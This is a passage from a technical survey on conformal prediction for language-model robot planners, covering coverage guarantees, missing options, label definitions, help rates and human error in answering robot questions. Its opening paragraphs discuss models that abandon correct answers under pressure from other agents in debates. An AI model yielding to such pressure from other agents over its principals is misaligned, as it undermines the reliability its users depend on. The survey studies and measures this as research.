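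Likelihood-ratio weights do not help here. The questions are equally common in calibration and deployment, so every weight is 1. One could count the conversation as part of the input, as S-ATLAS effectively does when it includes the other robots' choices in each calibration prompt. But an attacker can write a new conversation after calibration, which leaves no fixed distribution from which to calculate a ratio. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to debates between language models, suggests online methods for changing environments. These methods would need feedback and would still guarantee coverage only on average.

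Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored coverage to 90%, and to 84% among the vulnerable questions, by enlarging the sets from an average of 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system then acted alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 45% when it was calibrated and tested without pressure. This approach also requires the defender to know what kind of pressure to expect.

With a separate cut-off for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. The models are small by current standards and answered exam-style questions, so these figures may not carry over to a robot planner. Hu and Su recommend testing how often a model abandons correct answers under pressure before deciding to use it, because this predicted the loss of coverage better than the model's accuracy or confidence did. They also advise against letting a model act autonomously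 where other agents can influence it, even when only one option remains.

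## Who decides which options are listed and which are correct?

All the methods so far, including the repairs for changed conditions, choose from an existing list of options. The cut-off can remove options from that list but cannot add any. The methods also take the labels as given. Someone has marked an option in each calibration scenario as correct, and the guarantee covers whatever that person marked.

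### When the right action is missing from the list

If the planner has written the right action, the cut-off either keeps it or drops it. If not, KnowNo's fallback, "an option not listed here", becomes the correct answer. Without a fallback, no cut-off can help, because there is nothing right to keep. Coverage then has a ceiling:

P(right action in the set) = P(listed) × P(kept, if listed) ≤ P(listed)

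Suppose a planner without a fallback lists the right action in 90% of scenarios. Even if the robot keeps every listed option, its coverage is only 90%, so it cannot meet a 95% target. It can meet an 85% target if the cut-off keeps the right action in 0.85/0.90, or about 94%, of the scenarios where it is listed. For a three-step task with independent omissions, the maximum coverage falls to 0.9³, or about 73%.

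This does not contradict the coverage theorem. Suppose the right action is missing from the robot's list in 40 of 400 calibration scenarios, and an engineer gives each of these the worst nonconformity score, which is 1. At a target of 95%, the threshold is the 381st smallest score. Only 360 scenarios score below 1, so the threshold is 1 and every option stays in the prediction set. Formally, the set includes every possible action, but the robot can show the person only the ones it has listed.

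An engineer might also discard the 40 scenarios because their lists contain no right action to mark. Calibrating on the other 360 gives 95% coverage among scenarios where the list contains the right action, but only 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, among all scenarios.

Such ceilings occur in practice. When GPT-3.5 wrote joint actions for three robots, its list contained a valid one at only 48% of steps. In *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, Mullen and Manocha (2024) ran KnowNo's kitchen tasks with several OpenAI models and found that GPT-4 Turbo often asked for clarification instead of writing options, which capped its success rate at every threshold. The older GPT-4 was better at writing options.

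### What the fallback does

The fallback removes the ceiling on coverage by handing the planning to a person. In the extreme case, a planner writes four useless options every time, so the fallback is always correct. A set that always includes the fallback then has 100% coverage, and the tasks get done because the person supplies every action.

The fallback helps only if it is in the prediction set, which depends on the probability the model gives its letter. Suppose this probability is about 0.03 in the 40 calibration scenarios where the fallback is correct, and the correct option scores higher in the other 360. At a target of 85%, the threshold excludes the correct answer in 59 of the 400 scenarios, and all 40 can be among them. The robot then meets its target without reporting an incomplete list. At 95%, the threshold excludes the correct answer in only 19 scenarios, so the set must include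 the fallback in at least 21 of the 40. The threshold drops to about 0.03, other unlikely options also enter the set, and the robot asks for help in most scenarios. A model that scored the fallback highly only when the list was incomplete could reach 95% with far fewer questions.

The prompt that produces the list is part of what the maker calibrates. A new prompt changes the scores, which actions the model lists, and how often the fallback is correct. The maker can reuse the same 400 scenarios but has to once again generate the lists, mark the correct options, and compute the scores.

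A prompt can also contain information the robot would not have in practice. After corresponding with KnowNo's researchers, Mullen and Manocha report that the block-and-bowl simulation used different worked examples for each type of ambiguity. For instance, an instruction with a vague location came with examples of vague locations. A robot in a home does not know in advance which type of ambiguity it will encounter, so Mullen and Manocha used one prompt for all three types. KnowNo's guarantee still holds in each of its three settings, but only for a planner that gets this hint.

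### Correct according to whom?

In KnowNo, the correct option is the one that matches the goal sampled for the scenario. For the instruction "Put the Coke in the drawer", Ren and colleagues sampled the goal from two equally likely drawers. The prompt doesn't specify which drawer was sampled, so no planner can be right more than half the time without asking.

This affects how to read the earlier case of "Put the soda in the drawer", where KnowNo's bias toward top drawers happened to match the hidden goal. Ren and colleagues say the instruction is ambiguous between two drawers, but the counter held both a Coke and a Sprite, so there were four plausible readings. If all four were equally likely, a robot that always put the Coke in the top drawer would be right one time in four.

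The published sample included only successes, so it excluded any cases where the same bias led to the wrong drawer. The same doubt applies to at least one other case in the sample. A Red Bull and a bottled tea are on the counter, and someone says, "I drank it already. Can you dispose of it?" The only option labelled correct was to put the tea bottle in the recycling bin, although "it" could just as well be the Red Bull.

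Cases where the person wants the middle drawer get high nonconformity scores in calibration. But if a tenth of all tasks mention a drawer and half of those refer to the middle one, these misses account for only 5 of the 15 percentage points of error that the user allows. The cut-off can therefore stay the same, and the robot can keep guessing which drawer the person means.

Other definitions of "correct" would judge the same behavior differently. Suppose the planner gave these scores, which are invented:

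- 0.62 for the Coke in the top drawer
- 0.17 for the Sprite in the top drawer
- 0.12 for the Coke in the middle drawer
- 0.06 for the Sprite in the middle drawer
- 0.03 for "an option not listed here"

If the label is the one intended action, the scenario's nonconformity score is 0.38 when the person wants the Coke in the top drawer and 0.94 when they want the Sprite in the middle one. If the person would accept any of the four options, the prediction set has to contain only one of them, so the score is 0.38, from the option the model is most confident in. If the set has to contain every plausible reading, the score is 0.94, from the reading the model is least confident in.

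A requirement that the set contain only safe actions works the other way. Adding an option can help a set meet any of the other three definitions, but it can only hurt here. The table applies the four definitions to KnowNo's set for the soda and to the set with both bowls from the microwave example:

| The set must contain | Coke in the top drawer | Plastic bowl or metal bowl in the microwave |
|---|---|---|
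| The intended action | Passes, since this was the hidden goal | Passes, if the person means either bowl |
| Any acceptable action | Passes | Passes |
| All plausible actions | Fails, with three readings missing | Passes |
| Only safe actions | Passes | Fails, because of the metal bowl |

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) treat safety as settling the choice between a metal and a plastic bowl. Under their labels, the set with both bowls still contains every valid action, but it fails their stricter test, which requires the set to match the valid actions exactly.

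They scored the same prediction sets in several of these ways, on kitchen tasks with extra emphasis on safety. In their own method, GPT-4 Turbo uses explanations from similar tasks to reason about which options are valid before it chooses. Prompt Set has the model write out the set directly. The target for the two conformal methods was 85%.

| Method | Contains the intended action | Matches all valid actions exactly | Contains an action that departs from the instruction | Contains a potentially unsafe action |
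|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 37.5% | 51.0% | 7.0% |
| Prompt Set | 82.5% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.5% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 58.0% | 27.5% | 3.0% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 93.0% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

KnowNo and Prompt Set look about equal in the first column, the only one KnowNo's guarantee covers. In the second, Prompt Set does almost twice as well. Half of KnowNo's sets include something the person did not ask for, so a question based on such a set can be poor even though the set contains the right answer. For example, someone who asks for a soda might have to choose between Coke, Sprite and an apple.

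Liang and colleagues tried calibrating on all valid actions, but the resulting sets were very conservative and worked less well than sets calibrated on a single intended action. One likely reason is that the scores sum to one, so several valid options have to share the probability. Covering all four readings of the soda instruction requires lowering the cut-off to 0.06, which would let in options nobody wants in a clear-cut task.

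### Sampling more answers

A planner can improve its chance of listing a correct option by writing more options. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) have the model sample answers one at a time until the set probably contains an acceptable one. A new answer joins the set if its probability, adjusted for length, is above one cut-off and its similarity to the answers already there is below another. Sampling stops when a score for the whole set, such as the quality of its best answer, passes a third cut-off, or after 20 samples.

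The three cut-offs must be chosen together. For each combination, the method counts the calibration prompts whose final set has no acceptable answer. It then calculates how likely a count that low would be if the true failure rate exceeded the limit. With 400 prompts and a limit of 10%, a count of 25 or fewer would have a probability below 1%, so a combination with 25 failures is very probably within the limit. After correcting for the number of combinations it tests, the method picks a passing combination with small sets and few wasted samples. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, as in Proposition 1. If no combination passes, the method returns none, and the user learns before deployment that it could not certify the target.

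The benefit of sampling depends on how often the model writes an acceptable answer. If each sample independently had a 30% chance of being acceptable, nine samples would give at least 95% coverage. With a 10% chance, it would take 29 samples, which is over the limit of 20. Quach and colleagues use this calculation only as an illustration, since real prompts differ in difficulty. If there are no acceptable answers among the model's possible outputs for one prompt in ten, coverage cannot exceed 90%, however many samples it draws.

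Tests of the method used chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The average failure rate over 100 trials never exceeded the chosen limit. On the trivia questions, sets from stopping rules based on the model's probabilities were less than half the size of sets from a fixed number of samples, averaged over error levels. The method assumes that prompts are independent, which excludes dialogues where each prompt depends on the last. A robot planning several steps would therefore have to calibrate on whole tasks with this method too.

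*Conformal Language Modeling* filters answers after the model has produced them. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead calibrates the distribution from which the model samples answers. It also notes that other researchers now calibrate rules for reasoning models and agents, such as rules for when to stop reasoning or reject a run.

### Removing actions that cannot work

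Mullen and Manocha keep the list of options but change the scores. Their system, LAP, multiplies the model's confidence in each option by a feasibility score. In the simplest version, this score is 1 if every object named in the option is in the description of the scene, and 0 otherwise. Another version asks the model whether the action is "possible and safe" and uses the probability the model gives to "True".

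In the first example, the confidences were 0.49 for the plastic bowl and 0.33 for the metal one. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for the plastic bowl and 0.1 for the metal one, the new scores are 0.44 and 0.03. Only the plastic bowl stays above the old cut-off of 0.28, so the robot acts without asking. If the person meant the metal bowl, LAP has removed the intended action. This is a miss under KnowNo's definition of correct but a success under a definition based on safety.

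In the kitchen tasks with GPT-4, combining the two feasibility scores cut the help rate from KnowNo's 63% to 42% at a plan success rate of 70%. In the simulation, checking the objects alone cut it from 30.1% to 8.9% at a success rate of 60%. These success rates are well below KnowNo's target of 85% in both experiments. Mullen and Manocha tried a range of thresholds instead of calibrating one, so LAP's results have no guarantee. A developer could calibrate the multiplied scores in the usual way, since the coverage proof holds for any scores.

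A feasibility filter cannot raise the maximum possible coverage, because it adds no options to the list, but it can lower it by ruling out a correct option. The object check gives a score of zero to an option that names a hallucinated coffee cup, but it would do the same if the cup were real and the camera software had missed it. The check also cannot catch a nonexistent object that appears in the scene description. When a vision-language model described the scene, it reported such objects in 4 of 20 trials. Options naming them pass the check, so Mullen and Manocha used a separate object detector to screen for these objects.

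### Checking a single answer

Some planners cannot use a list of options. A program that plans from formal logic needs one formula that states the task, and there are too many possible formulas to list. Wang and colleagues' SCP-NL2TL therefore accepts or withholds a single translation, much like KnowNo with one written option and the fallback.

The system scores each translation of an instruction into a formula with two checks. In the first, a language model translates the formula back into everyday language, and a second model compares the result with the original instruction. If someone says "go to the hall within ten seconds" and the formula comes back as "go to the hall", the comparison should reveal the missing deadline. In the second, the system translates the instruction five times and measures how many of the formulas are logically equivalent. The final score is the average of the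 two.

The checks are useful because they catch different errors. With GPT-5.2 as the translator, 78% of translations were wrong when the repeated attempts disagreed, but 37.5% were still wrong when they agreed. Only the back-translation could help with those, and it helped modestly. Given one wrong and one right translation from this group, it ranked the wrong one as more suspect about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

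These scores determine how many translations the system can accept. GPT-5.2 got about 47% of translations wrong on average, and the system may wrongly accept at most 10% of all translations. With a perfect score, it could accept the 53% that were right plus 10% that were wrong, or 63% in total. With a random score, it could accept about 21%. It accepted 35%, about a third of the way from 21% to 63%.

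A further check, applied before translation, withholds instructions that look different from earlier ones. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold on instructions of medium difficulty and tested on the hardest, the check cut the share of accepted errors from 12.3% to 7.6%. When they set the threshold on the hardest instructions and tested on medium ones, the share stayed at 15.1%, above the 10% limit.

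### When the labels are wrong

The test data for SCP-NL2TL contain 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas. A translation that matches one reference counts as wrong under the other, so no check based only on the instruction and the translation can get both cases right. This limits how well any such check can separate right translations from wrong ones.

Labelling a robot's calibration set can go wrong in a similar way. Ren and colleagues describe a top and a middle drawer in the prompt, but their appendix lists the top and bottom drawers as the possible goals. An option naming the bottom drawer therefore matches one of the goals but neither drawer in the prompt. For home use, they propose that people state their true intentions while the robot collects its data. However, someone who asks for a soda to go "in the drawer" may not have thought about which one, and then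 there is no single intended action to record.

If a share η of the labels are wrong, a simple bound still holds:

P(right action not in the set) ≤ ε + η

When the planner misses the correct option, either the label is right and the miss counts toward the limit ε, or the label is wrong, which happens in a share η of cases. The true miss rate could therefore be as high as ε + η, or 20% with ε = 0.15 and 5% wrong labels. It would approach 20% if the labeller tended to approve the option the model ranked highest. Calibration would then overstate the planner's accuracy and set the cut-off too strictly. If the wrong labels were instead mostly on options the model rated unlikely, the cut-off would be too lenient, and the robot would ask for help more often than it needed to.

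Quach and colleagues prove that the set still contains an acceptable answer at the promised rate if the calibration labels sometimes reject an acceptable answer but never accept an unacceptable one. A labeller who is unsure whether an action is acceptable should therefore mark it as unacceptable, although this makes the sets larger. If the set has to contain every plausible action, the labeller should instead include the doubtful ones, because leaving a plausible action out of the label can let a set count as complete without it.

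## What determines how often the robot asks?

Calibration determines how often the prediction set includes the right option, but the robot has to ask more questions to reach that rate when the model's confidence scores are poor. In an extreme case from Wang and colleagues' tests of *CoFineLLM*, Gemma3-1B, a small open model from Google, steered an agent around a simulated grid by choosing among six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. Before any further training, the model gave high confidence to wrong actions throughout the test. With calibration for 95% coverage, its prediction sets contained all six actions at every step, so a person chose every action and every mission succeeded as a result.

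A score can be useful without being a true probability. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, note that the prediction sets stay the same under any transformation that keeps the scores in order. Squaring every score, for example, would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25, but calibration would square the cut-off too, so the robot would ask in the same scenarios. The robot can ask needless questions when wrong options in some scenarios outscore right options in others. If the cut-off has to drop to 0.30 to keep the right option in difficult scenarios, a wrong option that scores 0.35 in an easy one also stays in the prediction set, and the robot asks for help it doesn't need.

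### Spending the error budget on guesses

Even with a perfect score, the robot would still need to ask some questions, because people give ambiguous instructions. Suppose 60% of instructions are ambiguous between two equally likely goals, and the planner always gets the other 40% right. A robot that asked about every ambiguous instruction would have a help rate of 60% and never fail.

With ε = 0.15, it can ask less. A guess between two equally likely goals is wrong half the time, so guessing in 30% of scenarios uses up the whole error budget:

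0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15

Suppose 60% of instructions are ambiguous between two equally likely goals, and the robot is allowed to fail in 15% of scenarios. A guess is wrong half the time, so the robot can guess in half of the ambiguous scenarios and has to ask in the other half, which is 30% of all scenarios. In general, if a is the share of ambiguous instructions and ε is the allowed failure rate, the lowest possible help rate is a − 2ε. With a at 60%, this is 50% at ε = 0.05 and 58% at ε = 0.01, so avoiding each additional failure takes two more questions. With four equally likely goals, such as the four sides of a bowl, a guess is wrong three times in four. At ε = 0.15, the robot can then guess in only 20% of scenarios and has to ask in 40%. A more capable model can't ask less often than this if nothing in the scene or the instruction hints at the goal.

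Whether KnowNo reaches this minimum depends on the model's scores, and a model with accurate confidence scores does worse here than a biased one. If the planner gives each of the two goals a confidence of 0.5, the cut-off can't separate one ambiguous instruction from another. Calibrating for 85% coverage puts the cut-off at 0.5, so both goals stay in the set for every ambiguous instruction and the robot asks in 60% of scenarios.

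Now suppose the planner is biased toward one of the goals, as it was toward top drawers. The other goal's score is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5, although the person wants that goal half the time. The cut-off is then 0.3, which removes the other goal from half of the ambiguous scenarios. The robot asks in 30% of scenarios and fails in 15%.

Both planners meet the target, but the biased one asks half as many questions without understanding the instructions any better. Liang and colleagues make the same point about KnowNo's evaluation, arguing that a low help rate can be misleading because a good planner should ideally ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous.

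### Fewer options does not mean fewer questions

KnowNo's claim to minimize human help relies on a theorem that a single cut-off gives the smallest sets on average if the scores are true probabilities. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved this in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, also assuming that the right option's probability does not fall exactly on the cut-off in a sizeable share of cases.

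The honest planner breaks this condition, since its scores tie at 0.5 in 60% of scenarios. For ties, Sadinle and colleagues allow a rule that keeps some of the tied options at random. Here are two ways to do so in the example:

| Sets in the ambiguous scenarios | Coverage | Average set size | Robot turns to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal in 30% of all scenarios, both goals in 30% | 85% | 1.3 | 30% |
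| Both goals in 45% of all scenarios, neither in 15% | 85% | 1.3 | 60% |

The two rules are equally good by the theorem's standard, but one makes the robot ask for help twice as often. An empty set counts as the smallest possible set, yet KnowNo's robot asks for help when it gets one. Sadinle and colleagues' simplest remedy is to fill empty sets with the top choice of an ordinary classifier. This cannot lower coverage, and it would save the user an interruption. But the robot would then act even when no option reached the cut-off, which the user may not want.

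Liang and colleagues take the theorem to suggest that conformal prediction needs the least human intervention for a given success rate. This doesn't follow, even when there are no ties or empty sets. Suppose the scores are true probabilities, the cut-off is 0.21, and the planner meets these two scenarios:

- Scenario X has options at 0.55, 0.42, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.
- Scenario Y has options at 0.50, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.11.

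With the cut-off, the robot asks in X and acts alone in Y. Asking in X adds one option to the set and raises the chance of success by 42 percentage points. Asking in Y, with all five options in the set, would raise it by 50 points but add four options. The cut-off is therefore better if the aim is to show few options, but a robot meant to ask few questions should ask in Y first.

Wang, Sun and Dobriban work out the rule that minimises questions alone. The robot acts on its top option if that option's probability is high enough, and otherwise keeps every option. They call this rule Pure Singleton. They compared it with other methods on four-option exam questions from MMLU, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and a coverage target of 95%. RAPS is a calibrated relative of Simple Set that also penalises large sets. All the methods below had 95.0% coverage, on average over 100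 random splits of the data:

| Method | Average set size | Sets with more than one option |
|---|---|---|
| RAPS | 2.60 | 77.9% |
| Pure Singleton | 2.63 | 54.4% |
| Single cut-off, as in KnowNo | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| SOCOP | 2.48 | 58.7% |

RAPS and Pure Singleton have almost the same average set size, but a robot using RAPS would ask 78 questions in 100 scenarios and one using Pure Singleton would ask 54. Empty sets were too rare to affect the comparison.

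Pure Singleton is not a good way to talk to people, though. Each of its questions lists every option, including those the planner has all but ruled out, so the person gets no benefit from the planner's work. SOCOP, the method that Wang, Sun and Dobriban recommend, is a compromise. It derives its nonconformity score from the aim of minimising

share of sets with more than one option + λ × average set size

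and then calibrates this score in the usual way, so the coverage guarantee still holds. A very large λ gives KnowNo's cut-off, and λ = 0 gives Pure Singleton. In between, SOCOP saved about nine questions per 100 compared with the single cut-off, while the average set grew by only 0.05 options. Another version penalises only sets above a chosen size, which would suit a user who doesn't mind choosing between two options but dislikes longer lists.

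SOCOP does roughly what Ren and colleagues had left for future work. The tests used exam questions and images, so the saving for a robot could be larger or smaller. But the method needs only the letter probabilities that KnowNo already computes, so it would be easy to try.

The robot can ask for help just as often even when its prediction sets are smaller on average. With a version of PaLM-2L tuned to follow instructions, the average set in KnowNo's kitchen results shrank from 2.22 to 1.86 options, but the help rate stayed at 67%. The tuned model mainly produced fewer sets of three and four options, so the person had fewer options to read when the robot asked.

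### Early comparisons of scores and models

The 2023 experiments with KnowNo give an idea of how much the score matters. In the block-and-bowl simulation, Ren and colleagues kept the model's lists of options and the 85% target, and changed only how the model scored the options. The table gives the help rates:

| Type of ambiguity | Answer letters | Sentence probability | Sentence probability, adjusted for length |
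|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Spatial | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Numeric | 79% | 100% | 100% |

The numeric options varied most in length, since some name two objects and others three. With sentence probabilities, the average numeric set contained about four of the five options. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because adjusting for it did not help. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence is also more accurate when it answers a multiple-choice question. This may be because it sees all the options together when it picks a letter, but scores each sentence without seeing the others.

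The choice of model had a similar effect in the kitchen, where replacing PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5 raised the help rate from 67% to 86%.

### Reasoning from earlier examples

Introspective planning, the method of Liang and colleagues, improves the score with explanations from a knowledge base of 400 tasks. For each task, a person supplies the instruction, the scene and the valid actions. The model lists candidate actions and then explains why the valid ones are valid. Because the model is given the right answers first, it is less likely to justify a wrong one. In two earlier methods, the model wrote its examples without being given the answers, and Liang and colleagues found that this reasoning was often misleading.

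When the robot receives a new instruction, a program retrieves the three most similar instructions from the knowledge base and puts them in the prompt with their explanations. The model then lists options for the new task, explains which ones fit the instruction and are safe, and picks a letter. The probability of each letter is its confidence score, and calibration uses 400 further tasks and works as in KnowNo. If the reasoning moves confidence from wrong options to right ones, the calibrated cut-off rises and fewer wrong options pass it. Liang and colleagues found higher cut-offs with their method than with KnowNo.

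They also measured two kinds of mistake that success and help rates don't distinguish. The over-ask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot is uncertain and asks. The overstep rate is how often the robot is wrong when it is certain. The results below come from GPT-4 Turbo on the safety-focused kitchen tasks, with a target of 85% for the conformal methods. Auto-CoT is one of the two earlier reasoning methods.

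| Method | Help rate | Over-ask rate | Overstep rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Prompt Set | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Auto-CoT | 62.5% | 1.3% | 37.3% |

KnowNo asked for help on about half of the clear instructions, and when it acted without asking, it was wrong a third of the time. This is within its guarantee, which allows up to 67% of unassisted actions to be wrong at this help rate.

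Help rate alone is a poor way to rank these methods. Auto-CoT asked for help least often but overstepped most often. Prompt Set and the conformal version of introspective planning asked equally often, but Prompt Set overstepped far more.

The direct version never asked about a clear instruction, so its 67.5% help rate suggests that at most about a third of the tasks were clear. If about a third were, the drop in over-asking from 51.3% to 6.4% would explain nearly all of the difference in help rate between KnowNo and the conformal version. The reasoning therefore seems to have cut needless questions while keeping the useful ones.

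The direct version, in which the model writes out the options it considers valid, made fewer mistakes of both kinds than the conformal version. Part of the gap comes from the 85% calibration target, which allows the robot to guess wrong in up to 15% of cases. The conformal version also splits the model's confidence among the valid options when there are several.

Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the direct version comes with no guarantee of success. But a maker can get one by testing it. If the robot failed 7 of 200 new tasks that nobody had used to improve the prompts, the maker could be 99% confident that its failure rate is below about 8%. However, the maker can't choose the error level. If 8% is too high, the maker has to rewrite the prompt, because the direct version has no ε to lower.

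### Training the planner to ask less

*CoFineLLM* builds its penalty for wrong actions that pass the cut-off into the training loss. For each training example, the loss is

−log(confidence in the right action) + λ × excess

The first term is the usual one for training a model to choose the right answer. The excess is the amount by which the strongest wrong action exceeds the cut-off, and it counts only if the right action passes the cut-off too. With an invented cut-off of 0.20, three examples would give:

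| Confidence in the right action | Strongest wrong action | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the top row, both actions are in the set, so training pushes the wrong one down. In the bottom row, the right action is missing, so only the usual term applies. In practice, a smooth curve replaces the yes-or-no condition so that training can adjust the model gradually. The cut-off depends on the model, which changes during training, so the program regularly recalculates it on 400 calibration missions. A maker should use fresh missions for the final cut-off, because by then the model has adapted to those 400.

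The usual loss term was essential. Gemma3-1B's help rate stayed at 100% when it was trained with an earlier conformal loss, designed for image classifiers, that lacks this term. At the start of training, the model assigned such high probability to wrong answers that small changes to its weights hardly affected the loss, so the gradient was too small to guide training.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 4,000 missions, ten times as many as they used for calibration. The missions involved going to a coloured key, ball, box or door, picking an object up, or putting it next to another. They then compared training with and without the excess term, using λ = 0.1. The help rates are shares of steps, averaged over three runs:

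| Coverage target | Usual training | With the excess term |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

At the 95% target, the usual training cut the help rate from 100% to 12.7%, and the conformal part lowered it by only three more points. That further reduction still matters to users, because the share of missions completed without any question rose from 41% to 50%. Both versions produced correct plans in 98.7% of missions, well above the target, so both probably asked more questions than necessary.

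The benefit was largest at low targets and almost disappeared at 96%, even though training used a 95% target. This is probably because a stricter target makes the cut-off depend on the few missions where the model assigns very low confidence to the right action. The excess term has no effect on actions below the cut-off.

The researchers also tested the planner on 80 missions outside the training distribution, using the cut-off they had calibrated on the original missions. Traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars replaced the keys and balls, and the grid measured three squares by five. Adding the excess term lowered the help rate from 11.7% to 6.0% and raised the share of correct plans from 95.1% to 98.1%.

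Coverage therefore held under this shift, though the theory didn't guarantee this. The kinds of task were the same as in training, and the smaller grid probably made routes shorter, giving the planner fewer chances to go wrong. The test is decent evidence that the model can handle new objects, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of task.

### When the model gives no probabilities

All these methods use token probabilities, but some providers return only text. The maker can then score each option by how often the model picks it in repeated runs, much as Ensemble Set does. *API Is Enough* (2024) uses such frequencies in a conformal method for language models. The frequencies don't have to match the model's hidden probabilities, because conformal prediction needs only a good ranking.

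Frequencies are difficult to use because they bunch together on a few values. With 20 runs, an option that the model picks 10% of the time has a 12% chance of never appearing, which would give it a score of zero, the same as an absurd option. Suppose a maker calibrates on 400 scenarios for 95% coverage. If the right option never appears in 20 or more of them, the cut-off drops to zero, every option stays in every set, and the robot always asks. *API Is Enough* spreads the scores out by adding two finer measures of uncertainty, one for the prompt as a whole and one for each answer.

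Sampling may also help with reasoning models, even when token probabilities are available. The final letter tends to have a probability close to 1 once the model has written out its reasoning, but separate runs can reach different conclusions. Repeating the whole chain of reasoning captures some of this uncertainty, but it requires many long runs for each decision.

However, agreement between runs is an imperfect sign of correctness. GPT-5.2 produced consistent but mistaken translations into formal logic, and a planner with a consistent bias toward top drawers would also give similar answers across runs.

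In Liang and colleagues' approach, the model can explain that several options are valid instead of arguing for one, so when it then chooses a letter, its probability can still be divided among those options. Liang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 Turbo, and it may work differently in a model trained to reason toward a single answer.

The maker could also have the model write a confidence for each option. Models tend to overstate their chances of success, but this alone would not cause more questions if the numbers still put the options in the right order. Numbers that hardly vary are a bigger problem. Suppose a planner always gives 95% to its top option and 5% to the others, and the top option is right in 80% of scenarios. At a coverage target of 75%, the cut-off is 95% and the robot never asks. At a target of 85%, the cut-off has to drop to 5%, and the robot asks every time. Before relying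 on stated confidence, the maker can check whether it is higher in the calibration set when the top option is right than when it is wrong.

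## What if the human's answer is wrong?

Under Proposition 1, a task counts as complete whenever the correct option is in the prediction set. The person must therefore recognise that option, pick it from the list, and stop the robot when it is missing. If the correct choice is "an option not listed here", the person must also supply the right action. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on people helping faithfully. They assumed this in their experiments and left human error to future work.

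### What wrong answers cost

Allowing for human error adds one term to the bound. The task can now also fail when the correct option is in the set, the robot asks, and the person chooses something else:

P(task fails) ≤ ε + h × e

The failure rate is at most ε + h × e, where ε is the failure rate allowed when people always answer correctly, h is the help rate, and e is the share of the robot's questions that people answer wrongly. In the kitchen, ε was 0.15 and h was 0.67. If people get 5% of the answers wrong, the bound is 0.15 + 0.67 × 0.05, or about 0.18, so the guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to about 82%. The bound holds even if people tend to err in the same scenarios as the planner.

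In a task of several steps, one wrong answer can spoil the whole task, so h becomes the average number of questions per task. The table applies the formula to help rates from earlier experiments:

| Experiment | Questions per task | Guarantee if all answers are right | If 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, PaLM-2L | 0.67 | 85% | 82% | 78% |
| Kitchen, GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 85% | 81% | 76% |
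| Household missions, S-ATLAS | 1.3 | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Food sorting | 1.7 | 75% | 66% | 58% |

These help rates were measured, and the guarantee does not limit them. For a task with one decision, a developer can avoid relying on them by setting the help rate h to 1, as if the planner always asked for help. If people get 5% of answers wrong, calibrating for 90% coverage then guarantees at least 85% completion, whatever the actual help rate.

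Human errors lower the guarantee more if people do worse on the robot's questions than on tasks in general. Suppose people would be wrong in 5% of all kitchen tasks, but in 15% of those where the robot asks for help. The guarantee is then 75%, but a robot maker who had measured the error rate e on a random sample of tasks would expect 82%.

The formula also counts all failures equally. Suppose both options in the set are wrong. The task fails whether the person halts the robot or carelessly picks an option, but in the second case the robot carries out the wrong action and could put a metal bowl in the microwave. At the kitchen's help rate, up to 0.15/0.67, or 22%, of questions could offer neither the right action nor the fallback without violating the guarantee, so the person may have to halt the robot fairly often.

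A person who sometimes answers wrongly can still help a lot. Asking 67 questions per 100 kitchen tasks raised plan success from 62% to 87%. Wrong answers would have to spoil 25 of the 67 tasks where the robot asked, or 37%, before it did as badly as it did without asking.

### How well people choose from a prediction set

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object from a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence. A third had no help, a third saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw conformal sets, which varied in size but had the same coverage as the top-three sets. Participants with either kind of set knew its stated coverage and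 could choose an answer outside the set.

In every task, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three answers, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The gain over no help was 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. Accuracy was 56.9% for another 50 people who saw larger conformal sets, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49. Conformal sets clearly saved time only on the name task.

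In the trial, the sets helped, but people still fell far short of KnowNo's ideal helper. On the emotion task, the sets contained the right answer about 92% of the time, but people gave it only 59% of the time. So in at least about a third of cases, people chose a wrong answer when the right one was in the set. The model's top answer was right 67% of the time, so the model would have done better alone.

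The sets also helped most when they contained a single answer, which is when KnowNo acts without asking. In an exploratory analysis, Cresswell and colleagues found that accuracy fell and response times rose as the sets grew. People without any help did worse on the examples where the model was uncertain. A robot's questions are therefore likely to be harder for people than randomly chosen tasks.

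### Limiting people to the list

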